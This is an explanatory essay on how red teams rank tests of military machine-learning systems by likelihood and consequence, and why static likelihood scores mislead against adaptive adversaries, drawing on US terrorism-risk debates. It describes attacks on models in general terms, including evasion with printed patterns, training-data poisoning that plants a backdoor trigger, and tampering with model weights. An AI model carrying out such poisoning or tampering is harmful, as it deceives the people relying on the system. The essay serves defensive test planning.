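# Adaptive adversaries and the use of likelihood scores to rank red-team tests

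## How red-team tests are ranked by likelihood and consequence

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find flaws before an opponent does. Armed forces have long used red teams to test their own war plans and computer networks. They now also use them to test machine-learning systems, which are software that has learned a task from examples, such as picking out vehicles in drone video or sorting intercepted messages. No red team has time to try every attack, so a common approach is to rate how likely each attack is, multiply that by the damage it would do, and test the highest-scoring attacks first.

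The likelihood in that product is often a static likelihood score, which is set once and stays the same whatever the defender later tests or repairs. Whether this is sensible depends on the opponent. An adaptive adversary chooses or changes an attack in response to what it sees or infers of the defence, so repairing one weakness may make an attack on another more likely. Analysts of terrorism risk faced the same problem in the 2000s, and planners of AI tests can draw on their arguments.

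### What the red team does, and why it has to choose

The current rules for testing US programs against cyberattack are in DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February. (DoW is the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense, DoD, recently adopted.) The manual covers all of the department's systems, and the working group that plans the tests is to include AI specialists where the system calls for them. In each round of testing, testers who are independent of the developers attack the system using real opponents' methods, the developers fix the weaknesses found, and the testers check that the fixes work and have not created new weaknesses. For a machine-learning system, the attacks could include holding printed patterns up to the camera, slipping mislabelled pictures into a copy of the training data, or swapping the model file on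 a test server to see whether anyone notices.

Red teams cannot test everything. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel greyscale images has about 24,000 digits, and an attacker needs just one that the model gets wrong at the right moment. DoD's test office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. DoD (2025) also points out in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* that an AI system may keep changing while in operation, for instance when somebody updates its training data, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. The guide lists twenty-three threats to a system in use, from evasion to running up the owner's computing bill. Test periods are also limited, which is why DoW wants adversarial testing to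 be collaborative.

### Evasion, poisoning and weight tampering

Three attacks on machine learning matter most for the argument about ranking. The military examples given with them are hypothetical and illustrate how the attacks work.

Evasion is the use of a deceptive input to fool a model without tampering with the model itself. For example, the crew of a missile launcher might cover it with netting printed in a pattern that makes a drone's vehicle detector label it a civilian lorry. The crew doesn't need to alter anything inside the drone and only has to put the netting in view of its camera.

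Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, a navy might buy labelled satellite pictures to train a ship recogniser, unaware that an opponent has secretly added pictures of its own frigates, each with a small mark on the deck and the label "merchant vessel". The trained model recognises ordinary frigates well enough to pass its acceptance tests, but mistakes marked ones for merchant vessels. Engineers call this hidden response a backdoor and the mark its trigger.

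Weight tampering means altering the finished model file. A model's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. For example, someone with access to the maintenance computers for an aircraft's radar warning receiver could replace the file with one in which certain weights differ, so that the receiver classifies one type of air-defence radar as harmless.

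DoD's guide uses "model poisoning" for both data poisoning and weight tampering. The term covers added training data, altered labels, and changes to the learning process or the model itself. It is better to rank the two attacks separately because they require different kinds of access. Data poisoning requires access to the data supply, perhaps years before the system enters service, while weight tampering requires access to the model files. An expert may therefore consider one easy and the other nearly impossible.

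### The formula and where it came from

The usual formula for scoring an attack is

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if tried × loss if it succeeds.

Analysts call it the threat-vulnerability-consequence (TVC) formula. It descends from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and other dangerous plants. They break an accident into a chain of events, give each event a probability, multiply the probabilities together, and multiply the result by the loss. If a cooling pipe breaks once in a thousand years and the emergency pump fails one time in a hundred, a break without emergency cooling should happen about once every hundred thousand years. A branching diagram called an event tree shows all these chains. Analysts who applied the method to terrorism kept the tree and added the attacker's choices as further chance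 events, assigning one probability to the group picking the stadium, another to it picking a radiological weapon, and so on.

The formula entered homeland security partly through the division of money among cities. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a grant program for large urban areas, the Urban Areas Security Initiative. Many of those involved agreed that the grants should follow risk but did not agree on how to measure it. In 2005, Henry Willis and three colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined the terms in the monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk*. Threat was the probability of an attack on a specific target, in a specific way, within a specified period, such as the annual probability of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. Vulnerability was the probability of damage given such an attack, and consequence was the size and type of the damage. Together,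 the three give expected damage per year, which can be compared across cities.

According to the RAND team, a government would ideally compare how much risk each dollar removes, and dividing money in proportion to risk was only the next best approach until someone had the methods and data for that comparison. The same reservation applies to red teams. A high score means that the risk is large, but a week of testing there won't necessarily remove more risk than a week spent elsewhere.

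### How a likelihood rating comes about

To score likelihood before multiplying it by consequence, government assessors can use the method in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST produced the 2012 revision with the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and named military planners among the intended users (NIST, 2012).

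For accidents and equipment failures, an assessor who follows the guide uses historical evidence and other data. For a deliberate attack, the assessor typically rates the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, defines these in a scheme called Cyber Prep. Capability covers resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Intent covers what the adversary wants, what it wishes to avoid and how strongly it feels about either. Targeting covers how narrowly and persistently the adversary pursues one organisation or mission.

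The likelihood rating takes three steps and always covers a stated period, such as the next year. For the printed netting, the experts first rate the chance that the opponent will try it. They settle on "high" because the opponent wants its launchers to survive, has bought a similar detector to practise on, and knows which drones watch this stretch of front. They then rate the chance that an attempt does harm. Printed netting is new to the detector, but a human analyst reviews the video, so they settle on "moderate". Finally, the assessor combines the two ratings into one, for instance by looking them up in a table.

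An assessor may express the result as a word, a probability, or a score on a scale such as 0 to 100 divided into bins. NIST warns that experts can mean very different things by "high" unless the word is defined or tied to examples. NIST also notes that scores allow finer comparison, but that their values do not keep their meaning outside the assessment. A score of 60, for example, does not mean a 60 percent chance. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critical blog post, reproduces a footnote in which NIST acknowledges that assessors do not define a likelihood function in the statistical sense, and instead assign a score based on evidence, experience and expert judgement. NIST describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact but prescribes no algorithm for combining them, so a program that multiplies this score by a loss and calls the product an expected loss goes beyond NIST's guidance.

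NIST's guide also covers adaptive adversaries, in a passage on "threat shifting", which is when adversaries respond to the safeguards they perceive. They may delay the attack, choose a less protected target, add resources, or change the weapon or the path. Writers on crime and terrorism call the movement of attacks to a less protected target or method "displacement". NIST warns that adversaries' responses are not always predictable and that the validity of any risk assessment "is bounded in time". It wants organisations to maintain their assessments throughout a system's life. A program that assigns likelihoods once and never revisits them departs from the guide, even if it followed the three steps faithfully at the start.

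### What current US guidance asks for after a fix

Rating attacks requires a list of them. For AI, a leading list is MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of tactics and techniques drawn from real-world attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. NIST also has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and published a revised final version in 2025. An ATLAS entry is evidence that someone has used a technique or shown that it can work, but the program has to estimate for itself how likely a particular opponent is to use that technique against a particular weapon.

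Several DoD documents cover the testing of military AI in general. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports tests during development, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, and another guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems. Programs can also use the voluntary *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* to quantify AI risk. The tailoring guide of July 2025 and the testing manual of February 2026 address attacks most directly.

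The second version of DoD's tailoring guide relies heavily on ATLAS. Its tables pair each group of threats with security controls. Integrity checks and access restrictions protect against a poisoned or altered model, and the controls for a system in use include input validation and monitoring. The tables contain no likelihood ratings for a program to revise. After administrators repair a flaw in the software around a model, DoD wants engineers to test the model again, but the purpose is to make sure that the repair has not harmed the model's operation. Cybersecurity teams must also review the controls at least once a year.

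DoW comes closer in the 2026 manual. The working group carries out a mission-based cyber risk assessment and uses it to decide what to test first. The inputs include an assessment of the threat, the known vulnerabilities, and an analysis of which functions are essential to the mission, which correspond fairly well to the three terms of the TVC formula. Testers must then assess how the risk has changed after events such as a modification to the system, a newly identified vulnerability or a new method of attack. A repair is a modification, so a program could reasonably read this as a duty to review its ranking after every fix. The clause on repairs is narrower and requires testers to verify that the fix works and introduces no exploitable weakness. Neither clause addresses whether an opponent who finds one route closed has become more likely to take another.

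### The three-route example

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A program has one system, one red team and one unit of test effort to divide. The opponent will use exactly one of three attack routes. Experts have rated how likely each route is, and the program has estimated how much harm a successful attack would do, in arbitrary units.

| Route | Loss if the attack succeeds | Likelihood | Static score |
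|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Weight tampering | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The chance that the red team finds a route's flaw and the developers fix it equals the share of testing effort that the route receives. An attack always succeeds unless its route has been fixed, in which case the defender loses nothing. If half of the effort goes to poisoning, for example, a poisoning attack has an even chance of failing. In the TVC formula, the experts supply the probability of attack, and testing lowers the probability of success.

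With no testing at all the expected loss is 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 5.2. Write *e*, *p* and *w* for the shares of effort that go to evasion, poisoning and weight tampering. If the likelihoods stay where the experts put them, the expected loss is

5.2 − 2.4*e* − 1.8*p* − 1.0*w*, where *e* + *p* + *w* = 1.

Moving effort from another route to evasion lowers the expected loss at a constant rate, so the best plan on these assumptions is to put all the effort into evasion, which leaves an expected loss of 2.8. Putting it all into poisoning would leave 3.4, and all into weight tampering 4.2. Dividing it in proportion to the scores, as the RAND team described for city grants, would leave about 3.3. A program that follows the list would therefore test only evasion and would not test the route that could do the most damage.

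Even within this ranking method, a small change in likelihood can change which test ranks first. If the likelihood of weight tampering stays at 0.1 and that of evasion falls from 0.60 to 0.54, poisoning rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and both evasion and poisoning score 2.16. Any further shift puts poisoning first and moves the entire budget to it. This six-point change is too small to show on NIST's example scale, where 54 and 60 fall in the same bin.

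An error of that kind is familiar, and better intelligence might reduce it. It is less clear what the experts are estimating. A cooling pump has a failure rate whether or not engineers have just reinforced the pipe beside it. The 0.6 for evasion may similarly be a settled tendency that comes from the opponent's training, equipment and habits. Or it may describe only what the opponent would do before the red team starts work, in which case fixing evasion changes the number that justified fixing it. Critics of fixed likelihoods, defenders of expert probabilities and the two schools that directly model the attacker's choice disagree about a great deal, starting with whether 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can be treated as facts about the opponent.

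## The case that fixed likelihoods mislead

Critics of fixed likelihoods argue that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 depend on what the opponent knows and on what the defender has already repaired, so they are not facts about the opponent. They developed this argument in a dispute over a US government study of bioterrorism that assigned a fixed probability to every choice a terrorist might make.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

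In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents, including anthrax, by expected deaths from terrorist attacks. DHS meant the ranking to guide its spending on biodefence. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and published its findings in 2008.

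The review's technical chapter, the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, describes the method, which DHS had taken from reactor safety. The event tree had 17 stages. At one stage the terrorists picked one of eight kinds of target, at the next one of the 28 agents, and later stages covered how they would obtain, grow, dry, transport and release it. Five stages gave the United States a chance to detect or stop the attack. In principle the tree had about a billion paths. The experts gave every branch a probability, and every path ended in a number of deaths.

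The tree therefore treated a terrorist's choice of anthrax as the same kind of event as a burst pipe. Suppose scientists find that one of the agents is far deadlier than previously thought. DHS would raise the number of deaths at the end of the relevant paths, but, as the National Research Council pointed out, the probability that terrorists choose that agent would not change. Yet a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would presumably take more interest in it. The council made the same complaint about defences, because terrorists can watch what the United States does and react, and a static probability does not account for that reaction.

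The council wanted DHS to consider a decision tree instead. It resembles an event tree, but wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst works out which branch best serves the attacker's aims and assumes that the attacker takes it. Chance events, such as whether a culture grows, keep their probabilities. In an invented case with two agents, experts think there is a 0.9 chance that terrorists will use the first, which would kill 100 people, and a 0.1 chance that they will use the second, which would kill 500. An event tree gives 90 expected deaths for the first agent and 50 for the second, so the first ranks higher and the total is 140. In a decision tree, an attacker who wants the most deaths uses the second agent and kills 500 people.

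An event tree averages the losses across the attacker's options, while a decision tree for an attacker who wants the most damage uses the largest loss. Given the same options and losses, the average can't exceed the largest, so the event tree will understate the damage from such an attacker unless the experts put all their probability on the worst option. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) compares the two approaches and offers a model in which the defender can also act before and after the attack. The paper demonstrates the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, so the results illustrate the method but can't show how far wrong the 2006 ranking was.

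The National Research Council wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Its approach was to assume that terrorists would choose the attacks that best served their goals against the defences in place. The Council didn't claim that analysts could predict what terrorists would do, and it accepted that the resulting estimate of risk would be conservative.

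The council recommended that DHS not use the assessment as a basis for decisions until it had corrected the deficiencies. Some of these had nothing to do with adaptive adversaries. For instance, DHS used the wrong formula for the number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack had a 90 percent chance of evading the authorities, the formula gave 1.25 attacks when the right answer was 10. DHS had also divided all the risks in the final ranking by a constant so that they summed to 1, and had not published the constant. The committee noted that if cheap detectors and better quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third, no figure in the ranking would change. DHS therefore could not have used the ranking to tell whether its spending had reduced the overall risk.

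Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the review committee, use the September 11, 2001 attacks to argue against the DHS method. Their stronger point is that al-Qaeda picked the combination of target and weapon that suited its purpose, rather than drawing them at random. They also imagine experts applying the method before the attacks. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a tiny risk, which officials would have dismissed. This part of the argument is weaker, because any method that divides the future into enough scenarios will give each one a tiny probability, and the total can still be large.

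The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* also discusses red teams, in which people immerse themselves in the enemy's culture and tactics, then play the part of terrorists and try to win. The council considered this a fairly inexpensive way for officials to learn what they had overlooked, but cautioned that red teaming "only reveals vulnerabilities" and does not directly support decisions about how to divide money among different kinds of defence. A red team that gets a poisoned picture into the training data has shown that the route is open, but not whether defenders should spend the next month closing it or guarding the model files.

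The council also suggested using red teams to check the scenarios that the DHS assessment favoured. In programs that test military AI from a ranked list, the ranking instead determines what the red team examines. If the experts have overlooked or underrated a route, the red team, which is best placed to notice the mistake, will be testing other routes.

The critics are not independent of one another. The National Research Council's *Reprinted Interim Report* lists Gregory Parnell as the committee's chairman and Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox as members, and these three wrote or co-wrote most of the papers that make this case. The report's agreement with those papers therefore adds little support beyond the arguments themselves.

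### An attacker who sees the ranking

Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Cox, a risk consultant, made the argument most fully three years after the review, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). The paper begins with an attacker who knows the defender's ranking and uses it.

Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker expects the defender to have prepared for the top two and reasons that the bottom two probably rank low because they are hard to pull off, so it picks the third. That attack is now the most likely, and the top two have no chance of happening. However good the experts were, their ranking became wrong because the attacker anticipated how the defender would use it.

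A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an attacker has little idea which attacks would work and trusts the defender's analysts to know. It attempts whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed once the defences are in place, so the top-ranked attack is the one that happens. Brown and Cox remark that the analysts would have been just as accurate if they had ordered the attacks with a random number generator.

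The experts could have produced the same list in both cases. Whether the list is right depends on the attacker's decision rule, which is how the attacker makes a choice based on what it knows. The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula has no term for this rule.

Few opponents will ever see a military program's list, but they may be able to guess at it. If a navy suddenly starts buying satellite pictures from a single vetted supplier, an opponent might infer that poisoning had ranked near the top of a list. Opponents will vary greatly in how well they can make such inferences, and an attacker who can't make them at all can't respond in either of these ways. Brown and Cox make a further argument that holds even if the defender keeps everything secret.

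### An attacker who learns more before choosing

An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, A and B. Both sides start out believing that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or spread the same budget over both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Neither defense changes the chance that an attack succeeds. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

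On the face of it the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put everything into guarding against B. But suppose that before committing itself the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 0.6 chance that it discovers B will work, and then it goes ahead with B. There is a 0.4 chance that it discovers B will fail, and then it turns to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected number of lives that each defence saves is

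guard B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

split the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting saves 36,000 more lives than guarding only B. The defender who guarded only B identified the attacker's best choice based on present information and assumed that the attacker would still be acting on that information on the day of the attack.

The conventional analysis is right if research can't teach the attacker much. For example, if research could move the estimate for B only to 0.4 or 0.8, and the estimate for A only to 0.25 or 0.35, B's lower estimate would still exceed A's higher one. The attacker would choose B whatever it found, so the defender should guard B. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can learn for certain whether each plan would work, and who uses A if both would. This attacker uses A with probability 0.3, uses B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42,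 and otherwise doesn't attack. Brown and Cox's assumptions imply the following expected deaths.

| What the attacker can find out | Guard B only | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes its choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies faces several possible sets of attack probabilities, all consistent with what they know. Brown and Cox advise choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that is splitting, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 rather than 342,000. But if the attacker can learn nothing useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B.

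The case for splitting also depends on how much protection half a budget buys. In this example, half buys nearly as much as the whole, cutting deaths to 200,000 rather than 100,000. If half the budget left 300,000 dead, splitting would save 504,000 lives in the case where the attacker can research only B, and guarding B would again be the better plan. Red-team work could resemble either case. A week may be enough to find the obvious holes in each of several routes, or it may take the whole test period to make progress on one.

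Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that the attacker will then sometimes find that neither plan would work and call off the attack. This makes attempts less frequent, but the attacks it calls off would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack is 0.72 whether the attacker researches B alone or both plans, and only 0.6 when it can't learn anything useful.

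Unlike the attacker who reads the ranking, this one never looks at the defence and would make the same choice whichever defence the defender had bought. Experts who knew what it could find out could have stated the probabilities correctly at the start, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, and these would have stayed correct. The mistake is to ask the experts what the attacker would do with the defender's information. Brown and Cox agree that expert judgement is not itself the problem, and they say that analysts can and should model what the attacker may learn.

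An opponent could do this kind of research on attacks against machine learning. If it has bought the same vehicle detector, it can hold printed netting in front of the detector a thousand times and learn whether evasion works before anyone drives a launcher to the front. It may have no way to rehearse swapping a model file on a guarded computer. Experts who base likelihoods only on how hard each attack looks in general would miss what the opponent learns from its own tests.

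### When past attacks point the wrong way

Brown and Cox use invented records of about two thousand attacks, of types A and B, to challenge the idea that a defender can avoid guesswork by counting past attacks. The defender has only the totals, but the attacker also knows which attacks it assigned to elite members and which to ordinary ones.

| | Attack A: successes / attempts | Attack B: successes / attempts |
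|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone together | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks about four times as successful in the bottom row because the elites, who succeed far more often at everything, nearly always used it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Since A and B are about equally common, a defender who relied on the totals and had enough money to strengthen only one defence would choose the defence against A, and might not mind if some attackers switched to B.

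If the better defence against A pushed every attacker to B, a defender who relied on the totals would expect the overall success rate to fall from 29 percent to 11 percent. At the rates in the upper rows, it would rise to about 49 percent. The defender's measure of vulnerability was an accurate record of who had done what, but it did not predict what would happen when the attackers changed their plans.

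The example doesn't explain why elite attackers chose A a thousand times and B only eleven if B nearly doubles their chance of success. Perhaps A does more damage, or opportunities for B are rare. If they are rare, the elites can't all switch to B, and strengthening the defence against A may work after all. Brown and Cox say that attackers respond to costs and local opportunities, but they don't include these constraints in the calculation. The 49 percent is best read as what could happen if nothing prevents the elites from switching.

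In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a rejoinder to their critics, Brown and Cox (2011) reject the objection that good intelligence analysts would find out about the elites. They say analysts can't take account of what the attacker knows when the attacker knows more than they do. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting for the claim that experts' probabilities for the actions of states, fighters and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. This second argument applies to experts in general, so it would count equally against likelihoods they revised every week and likelihoods they never revised.

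The rejoinder also cites a published evaluation of a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to forecast political crises with 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. The evaluation found that a crude model could come close to both targets using little more than the past record of crises and slow-changing facts such as a country's population and whether it had mountains, but it called such a model useless in practice. A model that only carries the past forward will miss every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one. A static likelihood score has the same weakness. It may look accurate for years while an opponent keeps to its habits, then fail when the opponent changes them, which is when the defender most needs it.

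### Factors that move together

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can give misleading results even when an attacker has settled habits. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) examined a framework that DHS used for protecting critical infrastructure and objected, among other things, that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its three factors. The following example illustrates this objection with invented numbers.

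A maintenance computer holds the model file for a radar warning receiver. Experienced staff guard it in half the weeks of the year, when an intruder would succeed one time in ten. Trainees guard it in the other half, when an intruder would succeed nine times in ten. The opponent has an informant and attempts an intrusion only in the trainees' weeks, with a 20 percent chance in each. Averaged over the year, the probability of an attempt is 0.1 a week and an intruder's chance of success is 0.5. An assessor who multiplies these averages gets 0.05 successful intrusions a week, but the true figure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. On a second computer, attempts come at random with probability 0.1 a week and succeed with probability 0.7, so the true figure is 0.07. The assessor will rank the second computer above the first, although the first should rank higher.

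Strictly, the formula asks for the chance of success *if tried*, and an assessor who knew about the informant would have entered 0.9 and got the right answer. Brown and Cox similarly describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often. The chance of success if tried therefore depends on when this attacker tries, so an expert can't estimate it from the computer's security alone. Experts who follow NIST's steps could easily miss this connection, because they rate the attempt and the harm separately.

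Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula can't properly be added together, and that a defender can't use the scores to work out how best to allocate resources. Suppose an intruder can reach the model file through either the maintenance computer or a contractor's laptop. Securing only the computer may achieve very little, because the intruder will use the laptop, while securing both may remove the whole risk. A defender can't learn this from a score for either route alone.

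The best way to spend a limited budget also depends on whether chance or an opponent determines where harm occurs. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both versions for a defender who protects several sites, assuming that each extra dollar at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. If the danger is random, as with storms, the defender should concentrate on the sites where a dollar does the most good. If an opponent picks the site, the defender should spread the money to reduce the damage at whichever site would suffer most. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

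Ranking red-team tests by likelihood times loss suits hazards such as storms, which don't respond to defences. If an opponent sees the defences before choosing a route, a red team that ranks its tests this way is solving the wrong problem, and more accurate likelihoods won't help.

### How much the examples prove

The claim that an attack's likelihood depends on the defence and on what the attacker knows is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that attackers choose the attacks experts rated unlikely.

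Brown and Cox's examples establish the weaker claim but give little support to the strong one. Their attacker who avoids the top of the list also avoids the bottom, and the one who trusts the list follows its ranking. In the two-plan case, the attacker is still more likely to choose B (0.6) than A (0.4) after doing its research, and the defender's mistake was to treat A as impossible. The elite attackers move to B only if the defender makes A harder. The strong claim also could not hold for long as a general rule, because if attackers always chose the lowest-rated attack, the experts could reverse the list and predict every attack.

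In the rejoinder, Brown and Cox respond to the complaint that these are toy examples by arguing that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the claim they were answering. Barry Ezell and colleagues had written that conditioning a probability on current knowledge is no different in kind for terrorism than for natural hazards, and one attacker who responds to the analysis is enough to show a difference. But Brown and Cox also call the formula a prime example of an approach that analysts should not use. Whether that judgment is justified depends on how often real attackers behave like the ones in the examples and how much those attackers lose by switching, and invented examples can't show either.

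### The ranking fails in the three-route example

In the three-route example, the whole test budget goes to evasion under the static ranking, and the forecast loss falls from 5.2 to 2.8. But if the opponent wants to do as much damage as possible, can tell which routes are open, and can use any of them equally well, it will choose the route that causes the largest loss. Evasion would cause a loss of 0 because the developers have fixed it, poisoning would cause 6, and weight tampering would cause 10. The opponent therefore tampers with the weights, and the loss is 10 instead of the forecast 2.8.

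Evasion was worth only 4 to this opponent, so fixing it didn't change the opponent's plans. The program has spent its whole budget on a route the opponent was never going to use, yet it will report that it has cut the expected loss nearly in half.

The opponent takes the route that the experts rated least likely because it does the most damage, and would take it whatever the experts had said, so the example doesn't support the strong claim. The example also favours the critics by assuming that every unfixed attack succeeds. The experts may have given weight tampering 0.1 because few people can get at the model files. If an attempt worked only three times in ten, it would cause an average loss of 3, and the opponent would switch to poisoning, which causes a loss of 6. Testing evasion would still have achieved nothing, because it helps against a damage-maximising opponent only if evasion is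 already the opponent's best route.

The weaker claim alone is enough to overturn the ranking, even if the opponent is much less calculating. Suppose the experts are right that, before any testing, the opponent would use evasion, poisoning and weight tampering with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If one route is closed, the opponent switches to the other two and keeps the same preference between them. After the developers fix evasion, it is still three times as likely to use poisoning as weight tampering, so the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The expected loss is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.0, up from 5.2 before any testing.

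| Route that the developers fix | Likelihoods stay fixed | Opponent switches in proportion | Opponent takes the most damaging open route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Evasion | 2.8 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Poisoning | 3.4 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Weight tampering | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6 |

Evasion is the best route to fix and weight tampering the worst if likelihoods are fixed, but the order reverses if the opponent switches in proportion. The experts' figures and the losses are the same in both columns. Fixing evasion does harm in the second case because it moves the opponent from the least damaging attack to the other two.

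Some opponents who planned on evasion would no doubt give up or keep trying a method that no longer works. In this example, fixing evasion raises the expected loss if more than about 57 percent of them switch to another route, and lowers it if fewer do.

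## The case for keeping expert probabilities

Someone has to estimate how many opponents would switch, and intelligence analysts are the obvious people to ask because they study opponents professionally. Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) want to keep using the analysts' judgement. They accept that attackers adapt, but think experts can allow for this in their probabilities and revise them when the defences change.

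*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) makes the fullest case for keeping expert probabilities. Many of the same points appear in DHS's (2008) technical response to a draft of the National Research Council's review. The defenders are no more independent of one another than the critics are. Steven Bennett managed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS, and two of his co-authors, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, had polled experts and reviewed the literature for the department's response. They found that specialists disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism. That disagreement counts against the council's claim that probabilistic risk analysis was the wrong framework, without establishing that it was the right one.

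### What a probability of attack means

Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a degree of belief, given what somebody knows. An analyst who puts the chance of evasion at 0.6 means that evasion is the most likely attack given the baseline, their term for the opponent's present aims and abilities and the defences now in place. The analyst isn't claiming to have measured something about the opponent, as an engineer measures how often a pump fails. Ezell and colleagues therefore see no difference in kind between judging how likely an attack is and judging how likely an earthquake is.

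This is a reasonable account of probability, but a team choosing a test needs more than the baseline figure. After fixing evasion, the team can keep using 0.3 for poisoning only if it believes the opponent won't react. Otherwise it also has to ask the experts how likely poisoning would be once evasion is fixed.

Ezell and colleagues describe several ways to draw a tree of the two sides' moves and don't regard any of them as the correct one. In one tree, the defender makes decisions while the attacker's choices remain chance events whose probabilities depend on what the defender did. For the three-route example, experts could fill in this tree with three revised lists, one for each possible first fix. For the twenty-three threats in DoD's guide, they would need twenty-three lists for the first fix alone and more than eight million to cover every combination of fixes.

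### Why numbers are better than words

The defenders admit that the probability of attack is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. They don't expect an expert to know the chance that a terrorist group will use nuclear material in the United States within ten years, but an expert can compare two attacks. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material taken from a hospital, is technically much easier to make than a nuclear weapon, so the expert can call it more likely without estimating either probability.

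A ranking alone isn't enough for the threat-vulnerability-consequence (TVC) formula, however. Experts who agree that evasion is more likely than poisoning, and poisoning more likely than weight tampering, might assign them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first set gives evasion the highest score, but the second gives scores of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.5, which reverses the order. Experts therefore have to estimate roughly how many times more likely one attack is than another, which Ezell and colleagues think they can also do.

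If experts refuse to give numbers, officials will still act on their words, and words can hide large disagreements. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". State Department staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. He said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and learned that the department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

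A spread like that would matter a great deal to a red team. With a loss of 4, evasion scores 0.8 at a likelihood of 0.2 and 3.2 at a likelihood of 0.8, which is the difference between ranking last and first among the three routes. If the members of Kent's board had used numbers, they would have discovered before publication that they disagreed, though not who was right.

### What the analysts had already considered

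The National Research Council objected that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events. DHS replied that its analysts gave probabilities only after discussing what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, and considering the likely consequences. When DHS explained this at a meeting in February 2007, Stephen Pollock, a member of the council's committee, agreed that an analyst could account for an adversary's reasoning in a single number. DHS complained that the final report left out his view.

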